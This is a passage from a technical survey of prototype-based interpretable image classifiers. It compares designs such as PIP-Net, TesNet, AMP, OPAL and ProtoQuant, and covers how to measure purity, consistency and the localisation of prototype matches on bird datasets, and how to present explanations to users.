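The network then trains on the labels for 60 more epochs, with both terms still in the loss. Each class score is a sum of presence scores, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight. To push unnecessary weights to zero, training replaces each class score $v$ with $\log(v^2+1)$ before softmax. Suppose three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. Plain softmax would already give the second class 98.3%, so training would do little to lower the other two scores. With the logarithm, the second class gets 84.6%, so training continues to lower the others.

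On birds, PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional encoder, reached 84.3% accuracy with 495 prototypes. An average prediction used four prototypes for the predicted species and ten across all species. Of the 153,600 possible weights, 99.3% are zero, which leaves about five nonzero weights per species. With ResNet-50, PIP-Net used 731 prototypes and reached 82.0% accuracy.

Non-negative weights also let PIP-Net abstain. It skips softmax at test time, so an image without any relevant prototypes scores near zero for every class. ProtoPNet's class probabilities always add up to one, even if the network was trained on birds and the image shows a car. When Nauta and colleagues set thresholds so that a PIP-Net trained on birds accepted 95% of bird photographs, it also accepted 8.1% of cat and dog photographs and 1.1% of car photographs.

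### Purity

Nauta and colleagues measure consistency of meaning with a score called purity. For each prototype, they take the ten highest-scoring images and cut a 32-by-32-pixel patch from each at the best match. Purity is the share of these patches that contain the centre of the same body part, according to the part positions in CUB-200-2011. If seven of the ten patches contain a bill and the others contain different parts, purity is 0.7. The table shows average purity on test images.

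| Network | Encoder | Prototypes | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 202 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 731 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 495 | 0.93 |

Among the four older networks, those with fewer prototypes have lower purity, as expected from the sun and dog example. The most comparable figure for PIP-Net is 0.65, which was measured with a ResNet encoder like those the other networks used. Changing the encoder raises PIP-Net's purity to 0.93.

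Pretraining without labels explains only part of the improvement. After pretraining alone, purity was 0.29 with ResNet and 0.60 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, and training on the labels then raised it considerably in both cases. The size of the latent grid may also matter. Nauta and colleagues enlarged the grid in their encoders from 7 by 7 cells to at least 26 by 26, which makes the location of a match more precise. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) trained PIP-Net with a 7 by 7 grid and found a purity of only 0.34, but they also kept most of the encoder fixed, so the drop can't be attributed to the grid alone.

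A prototype can have a clear meaning but score low on purity because it has no fixed place on the bird. Nauta and colleagues give "anything bright blue" as an example. Purity also doesn't account for repetition, since ten copies of one perfect bill prototype would each score 1. Model builders therefore also need a measure such as distinctiveness.

### Prototypes at right angles

TesNet keeps ten prototypes per species but trains them to be perpendicular to one another. A patch can't closely match two perpendicular prototypes. If its cosine similarity to one is 0.9, its similarity to the other is at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. TesNet also gives each species its own subspace of the latent space, spanned by that species' prototypes. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, TesNet's distinctiveness was 82% with five prototypes per species, compared with 12% for ProtoPNet. With three prototypes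 per species, TesNet's distinctiveness was only 41%.

TesNet encourages right angles between prototypes through a penalty in the loss, which training can trade against accuracy. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* argues that such penalties eventually fail because of neural collapse. In neural collapse, which appears late in the training of classifiers, the latent vectors of each class converge on a single average, while the averages of different classes move as far apart as possible. If every patch of a clay-coloured sparrow had the same latent vector, all ten sparrow prototypes would converge on that vector too.

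The paper's network, AMP, makes right angles compulsory. If the columns of a matrix $U_c$ are the prototypes of class $c$, then

$$U_c^{\top}U_c = I$$

Matrices with orthonormal columns form the Stiefel manifold. After each training step, AMP's optimizer returns the prototypes to this set, so no two can coincide. Each prototype also has a weight that training can reduce to exactly zero. AMP starts with ten prototypes per species, but most bird photographs activate only three.

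Prototypes at right angles to each other can still lack a clear meaning. If one points towards "head" and another towards "wing", turning both by 45 degrees keeps them perpendicular, but each now mixes head and wing. AMP therefore adds two penalties, one on matches that spread across the image and one on prototypes that match the same region.

Removing the right-angle constraint lowered accuracy on birds from 88.4% to 85.2%. It also lowered consistency, the share of prototypes that land on the same body part in different photographs, from 76.8% to 65.0%. The constraint evidently helps, but the results only partly support the explanation. If all patches of a species had converged on one vector, prototypes could not have landed on the same body part so often. Perpendicular prototypes also would not fix such convergence, because there would be no different patches left for them to match.

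OPAL, by Carretero and colleagues, fixes the prototypes before training. The network has five output channels per species, 1,000 in all, and each prototype is the axis of one channel. Training adjusts only the encoder and the layer that feeds these channels, with cross-entropy as the only loss. As in PIP-Net, the network applies a softmax across the channels at each cell, so raising one channel's value lowers the others. It then takes each channel's highest value across the cells, scales the resulting vector to unit length and compares it with a target for each species.

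The target has equal values in the species' five channels and zeros elsewhere. The cosine similarity to the target is 1 if the evidence is spread evenly across the five channels, but only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ if it all falls in one. Training therefore favors finding five kinds of evidence.

To check that the five prototypes' matches come from different places, Carretero and colleagues count the distinct cells they select. Their collapse score is 0% if all five cells differ and 100% if all are the same. On birds, it averaged 1.7% with competition between channels and 77.3% without it, even though the prototypes were perpendicular in both cases. This is the clearest evidence that perpendicular prototypes can still point to the same part of a bird. But the score treats neighbouring cells as distinct, so five matches in different cells around one eye would also score 0%.

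OPAL's accuracy on birds was 85.6% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 84.2% for the plain network. With ten prototypes per class, some began to match background, so adding more does not necessarily add evidence. OPAL also gives up part of the original idea, because its prototypes are axes rather than stored examples. Carretero and colleagues illustrate each one with a patch from the photograph being classified and patches from other images of the same predicted class.

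### Clustering the features of a large encoder

Large encoders trained without labels often give similar latent vectors to similar parts of objects. Zhu and colleagues use this property of one such encoder, the vision transformer DINOv2. They discard background patches and group the remaining patches of each species into three or five clusters. Each prototype is a running average of the patches in its cluster.

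The sorting maximizes the similarity between patches and prototypes, on the conditions that each patch belongs to one cluster and that all clusters of a species are about the same size. With 1,000 patches and five prototypes, each prototype gets about 200. This prevents one cluster from taking all the patches. Without the conditions, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 9.3%. But a wing covers more of a photograph than a bill does, so clusters of equal size can't match the parts of a bird exactly.

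Once the prototypes are in place, Zhu and colleagues fix them and train one additional transformer block. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 91.0%. They also trained older designs on the same encoder, with five prototypes per species:

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88.2% | 1.3% | 12.0% |
| ProtoPool | 89.9% | 29.3% | 89.6% |
| TesNet | 90.4% | 58.6% | 81.9% |
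| Clustered prototypes | 90.8% | 66.4% | 94.5% |

The encoder accounts for most of the accuracy. ProtoPNet reached at most 80.2% in the original experiments and scores eight points higher here, while the accuracies in the table differ by less than three points. Builders who monitor accuracy alone would miss that almost none of ProtoPNet's prototypes consistently match one body part, even though the network classifies the species correctly in 88% of photographs.

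ProtoQuant, the network of Janusz and colleagues, leaves the encoder unchanged. It learns a codebook, a single list of prototype vectors (codes) shared by all classes. Training assigns each latent patch to the code with the most similar direction and moves that code towards the patch. It uses no labels until the next stage, when the network learns non-negative weights between codes and classes. The researchers suggest about ten codes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird classes.

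With ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant reached 87.6% on birds, close to the plain network's 88.4%. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it reached 77.9% with ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for the plain network. Purity on birds was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's.

When Janusz and colleagues then kept only the ten codes with the largest weights for each species, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. A scoring sheet listing only the full model's top ten codes would therefore have left out much of what the prediction depended on. Further training after the cut raised accuracy to 86.1%, so ten codes per species are nearly enough if the network has been trained to use only ten.

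In the method of Janusz and colleagues, each prototype is a code that tends towards the average of its patches. The patch that a user sees is therefore only a neighbour of the prototype, as in KMEx and the clusters of Zhu and colleagues. This qualifies Janusz and colleagues' description of their prototypes as faithful representations of the training data.

### Prototypes for a finished classifier

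*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) splits up the final layer of a trained classifier without changing any prediction. The classifier scores a species by taking the dot product of each latent patch with a weight vector $v$ and averaging over the grid. The method writes $v$ as a sum of prototypes, $v = p_1 + \dots + p_k$, so the prototypes' contributions add up exactly to the original score. It first finds recurring parts in the species' latent patches. These parts can't reproduce $v$ on their own, so the method divides the remainder among them in a way that keeps each prototype's heatmap close to what it was before.

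On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the initial parts alone gave 16.4% accuracy with three prototypes per class and 28.4% with ten. Adding the remainder restored the original 75.1%, so most of the classifier's ability to tell classes apart lay outside the parts the method had found.

A network is therefore not self-explaining just because the parts of its explanation add up exactly. The vector (2, 1) equals (2, 0) + (0, 1), but also (1, 1) + (1, 0). Both sums give the same predictions but different explanations, and the classifier provides no basis for choosing between them. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, the prototypes determine the scores, so replacing them generally changes the predictions. ProtoQuant lies in between, because it keeps the trained encoder but makes its own predictions from its codes. The method of Tan and colleagues is best understood as a post-hoc explanation whose parts add up correctly.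 Unlike KMEx and ProtoQuant, it has the advantage of describing the classifier already in use.

### Accuracy on CUB-200-2011 as of August 2026

The table lists published results, the encoder used for each and, where the same paper reports it, the accuracy of a plain network with that encoder. Carretero and colleagues state that ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net all used photographs cropped to the bird.

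| Date | Network | Encoder | Cropped to the bird | Plain network | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ProtoPNet | DenseNet-121 | Yes | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| 2021 | TesNet | ResNet-34 | Unclear | – | 82.7% |
| 2021 | ProtoTree | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Yes | – | 82.2% |
| 2021 | ProtoPool | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Yes | – | 85.5% |
| 2023 | PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Yes | – | 84.3% |
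| 2024 | Post-hoc prototypes | ResNet-152 | Unclear | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| 2025 | Clustered prototypes | DINOv2 ViT-B | Unclear | – | 90.8% |
| February 2026 | ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Unclear | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| March 2026 | AMP | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | Yes, at 448 pixels | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| August 2026 | OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Yes | 84.2% | 85.6% |

The last column is not a ranking of the designs, because accuracy also depends on cropping, image size and training settings. Cropping alone raised ProtoPNet's accuracy by 4 to 6 points, more than most of the gaps between neighbouring rows. ProtoPNet with DenseNet-161 reached 80.1% in the original paper but 83.3% in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, which used images twice as wide.

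Even without a prototype layer, the same network's accuracy varies between experiments. Plain ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 88.4% in the ProtoQuant experiments and 84.2% in the OPAL experiments. OPAL beats its own baseline by 1.4 points but falls 2.8 points short of the ProtoQuant baseline. To measure how a prototype layer affects accuracy, a builder has to train the plain network as well, with the same encoder, images and settings.

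## Finding the image region a prototype responds to

A patch network computes similarity scores on a latent grid, but users see rectangles on photographs. ProtoPNet draws one rectangle around the match in the new photograph and another around the prototype in its training photograph. It uses the same procedure for both, so an error in that procedure can affect both parts of the explanation "this looks like that".

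### From activation map to rectangle

Chen and colleagues draw the rectangle in three steps:

1. Enlarge the 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph, with smooth intermediate values between the 49 scores.
2. Keep the pixels whose value is at or above the 95th percentile of that enlarged map.
3. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains all of them.

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell nominally covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024. The second step keeps about 5% of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, or roughly 2,500. If these form a round spot over one high-scoring cell, the spot is about 57 pixels wide, and the rectangle around it has about three times the cell's nominal area.

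The rectangle can also be much larger. Suppose two cells have equally high scores, one in the second row and column and the other in the sixth. Each spot is then about 40 pixels wide, and their centres are 128 pixels apart across and down. The rectangle around both spots measures 168 by 168 pixels and covers 56% of the photograph, although most of the area inside it matched poorly.

The percentile is computed from the same map, so even a prototype that matches nothing in the photograph gets a rectangle. *ProtoTree*, the decision-tree network, sets every cell except the highest to zero before enlarging the map. This avoids rectangles that span two distant spots, but the rectangle is still accurate only if the cell depends on the pixels directly beneath it.

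### What one cell depends on

A cell's receptive field grows with every layer of the encoder. If it is $r$ pixels wide before a layer, its width afterwards is

$$r' = r + (k-1)\,j$$

where $k$ is the width of the layer's filter and $j$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells at that depth. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers with filters three cells wide, and five pooling layers that each double $j$. By the last pooling layer, the receptive field is 268 pixels wide, more than the photograph itself. The centre cell can therefore depend on the whole photograph. A corner cell can depend on 150 by 150 pixels, because the rest of its receptive field lies outside the image.

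The receptive field covers 70% of the photograph on average across all 49 cells, which matches the figure in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* for VGG-19. The paper reports an average of 100% for most other encoders used in ProtoPNet and its successors. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

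The rectangle may also be in the wrong place. If an encoder swapped the rows and columns of its latent grid before the prototype layer, most rectangles would move to another part of the photograph. Every class total would stay the same, because ProtoPNet computes it from the highest scores without using their positions. Ordinary encoders are not designed to do this, but ProtoPNet's loss does not require a cell to describe the pixels beneath it.

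The rectangle may be correct even if the cell has a large receptive field, because the cell may depend only weakly on most of the pixels in that field. Checking the rectangle requires measuring how much each pixel influences the cell.

### Tracing a score back to its pixels

Attribution methods estimate how much each pixel contributed to a chosen number, here a prototype's highest score. The simplest use the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrads averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image to reduce random variation. Xu-Darme and colleagues also multiply each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's value.

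ProtoVAE's relevance maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network. Each layer divides the share it receives among its inputs according to fixed rules that keep the total the same. If a score of 4 depends on two inputs in a ratio of three to one, they receive 3 and 1, and then divide these amounts among their own inputs. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) adds a rule for passing relevance through ProtoPNet's similarity layer.

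Unlike enlargement, these methods take the encoder's weights into account. But they can disagree with one another, so they need testing too.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested SmoothGrads, PRP and the enlarged map by deletion. They ranked the pixels by each method, blacked out the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 2%, and measured the prototype's score at the same cell each time. The score should fall quickly if the pixels that matter are ranked highest.

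A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), adds a random ranking as a baseline. The table shows the average share of the original score that remained during deletion on test photographs; a lower share is better. All four networks use a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
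|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

ProtoPNet's enlarged map is clearly better than chance on cropped birds, where the bird fills most of the picture. It is only slightly better than chance on cars, and ProtoTree's version is close to random on uncropped birds. PRP ranks the pixels best in all four rows, but takes about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrads with ten noisy copies.

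Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletions to 10% of the image and found that ProtoPNet's prototypes lost over 80% of their score before 2% of the pixels were deleted. For ProtoTree's prototypes, and those of a ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop required deleting about 7%. The researchers take these areas as estimates of the region that effectively determines the score. This suggests that a small share of the pixels can have most of the influence even when the receptive field covers the whole image.

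The comparison between ProtoTree and ProtoPNet is less certain because their similarity formulas differ. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, ProtoPNet's score drops 80% from its value at an exact match when the squared distance reaches about 0.19. ProtoTree's score, $e^{-d^2}$, drops that far only at 1.6. ProtoTree may therefore need more deletions even if its prototypes depend on an equally small region. Deletion also shows only that a match depends on certain pixels, and the remaining pixels may still contribute.

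Xu-Darme and colleagues then checked whether the highlighted pixels lay on the bird, using the outlines supplied with CUB-200-2011. They counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of its most relevant pixels fell inside the outline. This was true of 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes with the enlarged map, but of only one prototype (0.5%) with PRP. Someone who used the rectangles to decide which prototypes to delete might have removed dozens of useful ones.

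An imprecise rectangle can also hide a real shortcut, such as a watermark. Even with better attribution, a network can still appear to rely on the background. For the ProtoPNet with VGG-19, PRP placed 10.0% of the prototypes on the background, compared with 15.4% for the enlarged map.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are regions of an image, and the winnings are the prototype's similarity score. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of region $i$ out of $n$ regions is

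$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all regions. This is the average amount by which region $i$ raises the score when the regions appear one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose a photograph contains a head and a branch. The score is 0 when both are hidden, 3 with only the head visible, 1 with only the branch visible and 5 with both. The head adds 3 if it is revealed first and 4 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The branch adds 1 or 2, so its value is 1.5. The two values sum to 5, the full score. A rectangle around the head would give the branch no credit.

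An exact calculation for 49 regions would require scoring about 563 trillion combinations, so practical methods estimate the values. *Keep the Faith* (2023) introduces ProtoPFaith, which estimates them for ProtoPNet's similarity scores after minor changes to the architecture. The paper compares ProtoPFaith with ProtoPNet's own explanations using the area over the perturbation curve, which measures how far a score falls as pixels are removed in order of their supposed relevance. ProtoPFaith did better by a factor of more than 1,000 in every experiment.

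A ratio this large probably means ProtoPNet's figure was close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with its results on cropped birds in the deletion table. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Shapley values also depend on what fills a hidden region. Black, grey and blurred fills can produce different values, and the encoder has probably seen few photographs with large blank areas.

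### Altering everything outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the highest-scoring prototype for each test photograph of a bird and drew a box around the region highlighted for it. An algorithm then changed the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that prototype's score. Attacks on the similarity score can usually change the whole image, but this one left the box unchanged.

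If the box contained everything that mattered, altering the pixels outside it would not change the score. With a ResNet-34 encoder, ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. Sacha and colleagues used the 90th percentile for the box instead of ProtoPNet's usual 95th. The 95th-percentile box is smaller and leaves more pixels to alter, so the results would probably have been worse with it.

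To fix this, they added a second pass to each training step. The network processes the photograph once, blanks out everything except the region that one prototype matched, and processes the result again. A new term in the loss penalizes differences between the two activation maps. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise.

The table shows results before and after the remedy. Box movement is 1 minus the overlap between the box's old and new positions.

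| Network | Box movement | Fall in score | Accuracy on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% → 8.5% | 23.7% → 1.7% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% → 9.0% | 3.4% → 0.1% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% → 30.0% | 11.2% → 8.4% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% → 20.7% | 6.5% → 1.7% | 70.4% → 78.0% |

The remedy helped every network, though ProtoPool only a little. The improvements may be slightly overstated, because Sacha and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its results on this same test. The fall in score is also a poor basis for comparing networks with different similarity formulas. ProtoTree's score fell by only 6.5% before the remedy, but its accuracy dropped by 12.1 points, the most of any network.

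Most of ProtoPNet's improvement on birds came from covering random rectangles. This alone reduced the fall in score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. Adding the second pass reduced the fall to 1.7%, but accuracy dropped back to 76.5% and training took about 40% longer. On Stanford Cars, covering rectangles alone barely changed the fall, which was 28.3% compared with 28.4% for the untreated network. Combining it with the second pass reduced the fall to 1.3%.

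The algorithm searches for the most harmful changes, which ordinary backgrounds are unlikely to contain. The test therefore measures how much pixels outside the box can affect a match, not how much they affected it in the original photograph.

### Limiting the receptive field

PixPNet calculates the exact receptive field of every cell and cuts standard encoders off at an earlier layer, where the fields are smaller. To draw a heatmap, it assigns each cell's score to every pixel in that cell's receptive field and keeps the highest score where fields overlap.

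The table shows how much the smaller receptive fields reduce accuracy on uncropped bird photographs. Each encoder appears twice, once cut off after its fourth pooling layer and once after its fifth, with the average share of the photograph that a cell can depend on.

| Encoder | Share, fourth pooling | Accuracy | Share, fifth pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
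| VGG-16 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |

Cutting an encoder off one stage earlier lowers accuracy by about three points. Some of that loss may come from having fewer layers rather than smaller receptive fields. The most accurate PixPNet, with a ResNeXt encoder, reached 81.8%, but its cells can depend on the entire photograph. The paper lists this version among the networks that localize to parts, although by its own argument only the versions with smaller receptive fields do.

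For VGG-13 cut off at the fourth pooling layer, a cell can depend on at most 76 by 76 pixels. This region has nearly twice the area of ProtoPNet's usual rectangle, but it contains every pixel that can affect the score.

The paper also tested its heatmaps by starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in order of their supposed relevance. With VGG-13, the prototype regained its original score after 13.0% of the pixels were restored, compared with 84.1% when the order came from the enlarged map. PixPNet has a built-in advantage in this test, because restoring a cell's whole receptive field always restores its score.

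PRP did badly in one of these tests, with ResNet-50, where it needed 100% of the pixels, slightly more than the enlarged map's 97.8%. Xu-Darme and colleagues had found it the best method with the same encoder. PRP's special rule for distances may not suit PixPNet, which measures similarity by angle. Anyone using PRP should therefore test it on the actual network.

### Consistency and stability

A rectangle can be accurate even if it falls on a bird's head in one photograph and on its feet in the next. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured such shifts between body parts with two scores. For both, they centred a 72 by 72 pixel box on the best match and recorded which of the 15 marked body parts it contained.

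The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their species. For a species with 30 test photographs, a prototype is consistent if its box contains the same part, such as the bill, in at least 24 of them. Purity uses only the ten strongest matches of each prototype.

The stability score is the percentage of cases, averaged over all prototypes, in which the box still contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added to the photograph. The table shows results with a ResNet-34 encoder.

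| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Across five encoders, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%, so most of its prototypes did not consistently respond to one body part. Huang and colleagues also observe that more accurate networks tend to be more consistent, though Zhu and colleagues' ProtoPNet was both accurate and highly inconsistent.

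Huang and colleagues' network improves both scores through two changes. First, only a species' own prototypes contribute to its total, which raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%. Second, training makes the final latent grid preserve the similarities between cells in an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller. This added another 3.1 points.

The box covers about 10% of the photograph, which limits what the two scores can show. A box on the head may contain the bill, the eye and the crown, so a prototype can count as consistent even when it is unclear which of these parts it matches. The stability score can be too strict, because a match counts as unstable if noise moves the box by a few pixels and the eye falls just outside, even though the box is still on the head. The synthetic FunnyBirds dataset has precise part annotations that allow finer measurements, and *Tell me why* (2025)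 adapts both scores to them.

Both scores also depend on the method used to locate the match. For one trained PixPNet with VGG-13, consistency was 66.9% with the receptive-field map but 48.1% with the enlarged map. A low score may therefore result from the map rather than the prototypes.

A high score does not make a network self-explaining either. With four encoders, the post-hoc prototypes of Tan and colleagues scored 3.8 to 9.4 points higher on consistency than earlier networks, but they are only one of many ways to divide up the classifier's weights.

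### Whole-input prototypes

Whole-input prototypes avoid the cropping problem because the network compares complete images. Xu-Darme and colleagues leave them out of their study for this reason. A user who sees two whole digits side by side has seen everything the network compared, if the displayed prototype is accurate.

It remains unclear which features produced the match, as in the example of KMEx and the two warblers. Relevance maps such as ProtoVAE's can narrow this down, but a builder has to test them in the same way as the maps for patches. Even a correct map gives only a location, and this is true for patches too. If the map highlights a warbler's wing stripe, the network may be responding to the stripe's colour, shape or contrast with the rest of the wing.

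### Checks for a builder

These checks are in rough order of effort. The first three need no extra training or annotations.

1. Calculate the receptive field and draw it next to the rectangle. If it covers most of the photograph, describe the rectangle to users as the location of the strongest match, not as everything the match depended on.

2. Look at the 49 scores before enlarging them. If two distant cells have almost the same score, draw two boxes. If all the scores are low, do not draw any.

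3. Shift the photograph by 32 pixels. The highest-scoring cell should move by one. If it stays where it was or jumps elsewhere, the score depends on something other than the part in the rectangle.

4. Run the deletion test on a sample of matches, with the enlarged map, an attribution method and random pixels. Use the map that lowers the score fastest. If none of them does clearly better than random, do not show users a region.

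5. Replace everything outside the rectangle, first with grey and then with the background of another photograph. If the score changes a lot, retrain with random rectangles covered. If that is not enough, as on Stanford Cars, add the second pass.

6. Add noise and record how often the best match moves to another part. If the dataset has no marked parts, ask someone who knows the subject to name what each rectangle shows in ten test photographs per prototype. Hide the prototype itself from them, or they may name the part they expect to see.

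## Presenting a prototype so that a person can read it

A well-placed rectangle shows where a prototype matched, but the reader still has to work out how much the match affected the output and what the two patches have in common.

### What a full display contains

On the scoring sheet of Chen and colleagues, each prototype of a class has its own row. The row contains the new photograph with a box around the match, the prototype's patch, the training photograph it came from, the activation map, the similarity score, the final-layer weight, and the points, which are the score times the weight. A sheet for all 200 species has 2,000 rows, and a builder has to shorten it without misstating the computation:

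- Prototypes of other species can go if their weights are close enough to zero. Even 1,990 weights of 0.01, with scores averaging 0.5, would add about 10 points, almost as much as the woodpecker's head and wing together. It is safest to add them up and print the sum.
- Most species can go too, but the runner-up has to stay.
- Weak rows can share one line with a subtotal. Suppose the right species scores 6.5, 4.4 and eight times 1, and its rival scores 7, 4.5 and eight times 0.5. The right species wins by 18.9 to 15.5, but the top two rows alone would favour the rival.
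- If the weights differ, the display needs the points more than the scores.
- The activation map can go if a box marks the match. If it stays, all maps need the same colour scale. With colours fitted to each map separately, a match that scores 0.5 looks as red as one that scores 6.5.

A reader may not recognise what a small patch shows without the source photograph, even though the photograph plays no part in the calculation. A score of 6.499 also means little on its own, so it helps to print the prototype's usual score on photographs of its own species next to it.

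### Whole images and paths through a tree

The digit network of Li and colleagues can be presented with only 15 small drawings and the weights. KMEx shows whole training photographs in place of its cluster centres. Neither display singles out a part of an image.

A tree replaces the sum with a sequence of decisions. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, in which each node shows a prototype patch beside the complete training photograph it came from. For example, a photograph of a white-breasted nuthatch matches, in turn, a dark tail, a contrasting eye, a sky background, a white chest and a blue-grey wing. The sky match is a bias that the network learned from its training data, and a reader can easily spot it in the path.

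During training, however, each node of the tree sends the image down both branches, with a probability for "present" and the remainder for "absent". The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by these products. If the likelier branch has a probability of 0.9 at each of eight nodes, the leaf at the end receives only $0.9^8 = 43\%$ of the weight, so a display of that path alone would omit the leaves that carry more than half of it.

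Nauta and colleagues solve this by using a single path at test time. Following the likelier branch at each node gave the same label as the full average for 98.7% of the bird photographs, so about 75 of the 5,794 test photographs changed labels. Choosing the most probable leaf gave the same label for 99.9%, and accuracy went from 82.20% to 82.19%. The path then has between three and nine nodes. A builder who shows users a path should also deploy the single-path version, so that the display describes the decision exactly.

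The nodes can still be hard to read. Prototypes near the top of the tree are sometimes less clear than those near the leaves, probably because a single patch there has to divide many species into two groups. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a path with similarities between 0.960 and 0.993, out of a maximum of 1, although the matched patches may look quite different to a person. "Absent" is also ambiguous, since a bird may have a red chest that the photograph doesn't show.

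### Colour, shape or texture?

A more basic problem with all these displays is that they don't show which visual property the network responded to. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* gives the example of two matching white pelican heads, where a reader can't tell whether the network responded to the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. People tend to judge similarity by shape, whereas networks trained on ImageNet often rely heavily on texture, so a reader's guess may be systematically wrong.

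In another example from the paper, a prototype from a spotted catbird shows greenish plumage, and the network matches it to a patch of a different colour on another species. A person would probably reject the match, but the network relied on a dotted pattern that the two patches share.

### Altering one feature at a time

The same paper measures how much a match depends on each of five features. It alters them one at a time:

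- For contrast, it blends the photograph with its mean grey value.
- For saturation, it blends the photograph with a greyscale copy.
- For hue, it shifts every pixel's hue, which can turn a blue bird purple.
- For shape, it displaces the pixels along sine waves, which bends the outlines.
- For texture, it applies a denoising filter that smooths fine plumage but keeps the overall shape.

The researchers tuned the alterations until each one moved the training images by the same average distance in latent space. Without this step, hue could seem important just because the colour change was more drastic than the other alterations.

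Let $g_k$ be a prototype's score for image $k$ and $\hat{g}_k$ its score at the same cell after one alteration. The local importance of the altered feature is the drop in score, and its global importance is a weighted average over the training images:

$$\phi_k = g_k - \hat{g}_k \qquad \phi_{\text{global}} = \frac{\sum_k \phi_k\, g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

The weights keep images without the part from diluting the result. Suppose a beak prototype's score drops from 4 to 1 on one photograph when the hue changes, but stays at 0.2 on a photograph without a beak. The plain average of the two drops is 1.5, and the weighted average is 2.9.

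Applying this to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes showed that hue, shape and texture varied widely in importance from one prototype to the next, while saturation and contrast had only a moderate influence. Some results contradicted what the patches suggest. One prototype shows webbed red feet, but it depends on hue and hardly at all on shape, and it also matches red feet without webs in other species. Another shows a red eye, but it responds to the light and dark stripes around the eye and also matches birds with black eyes.

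The method can also distinguish prototypes that look alike. Of four similar white pelican prototypes, one depends mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue, and one on texture. But most of the 93 same-species pairs that were very close in latent space but not identical had similar importances, which suggests redundancy.

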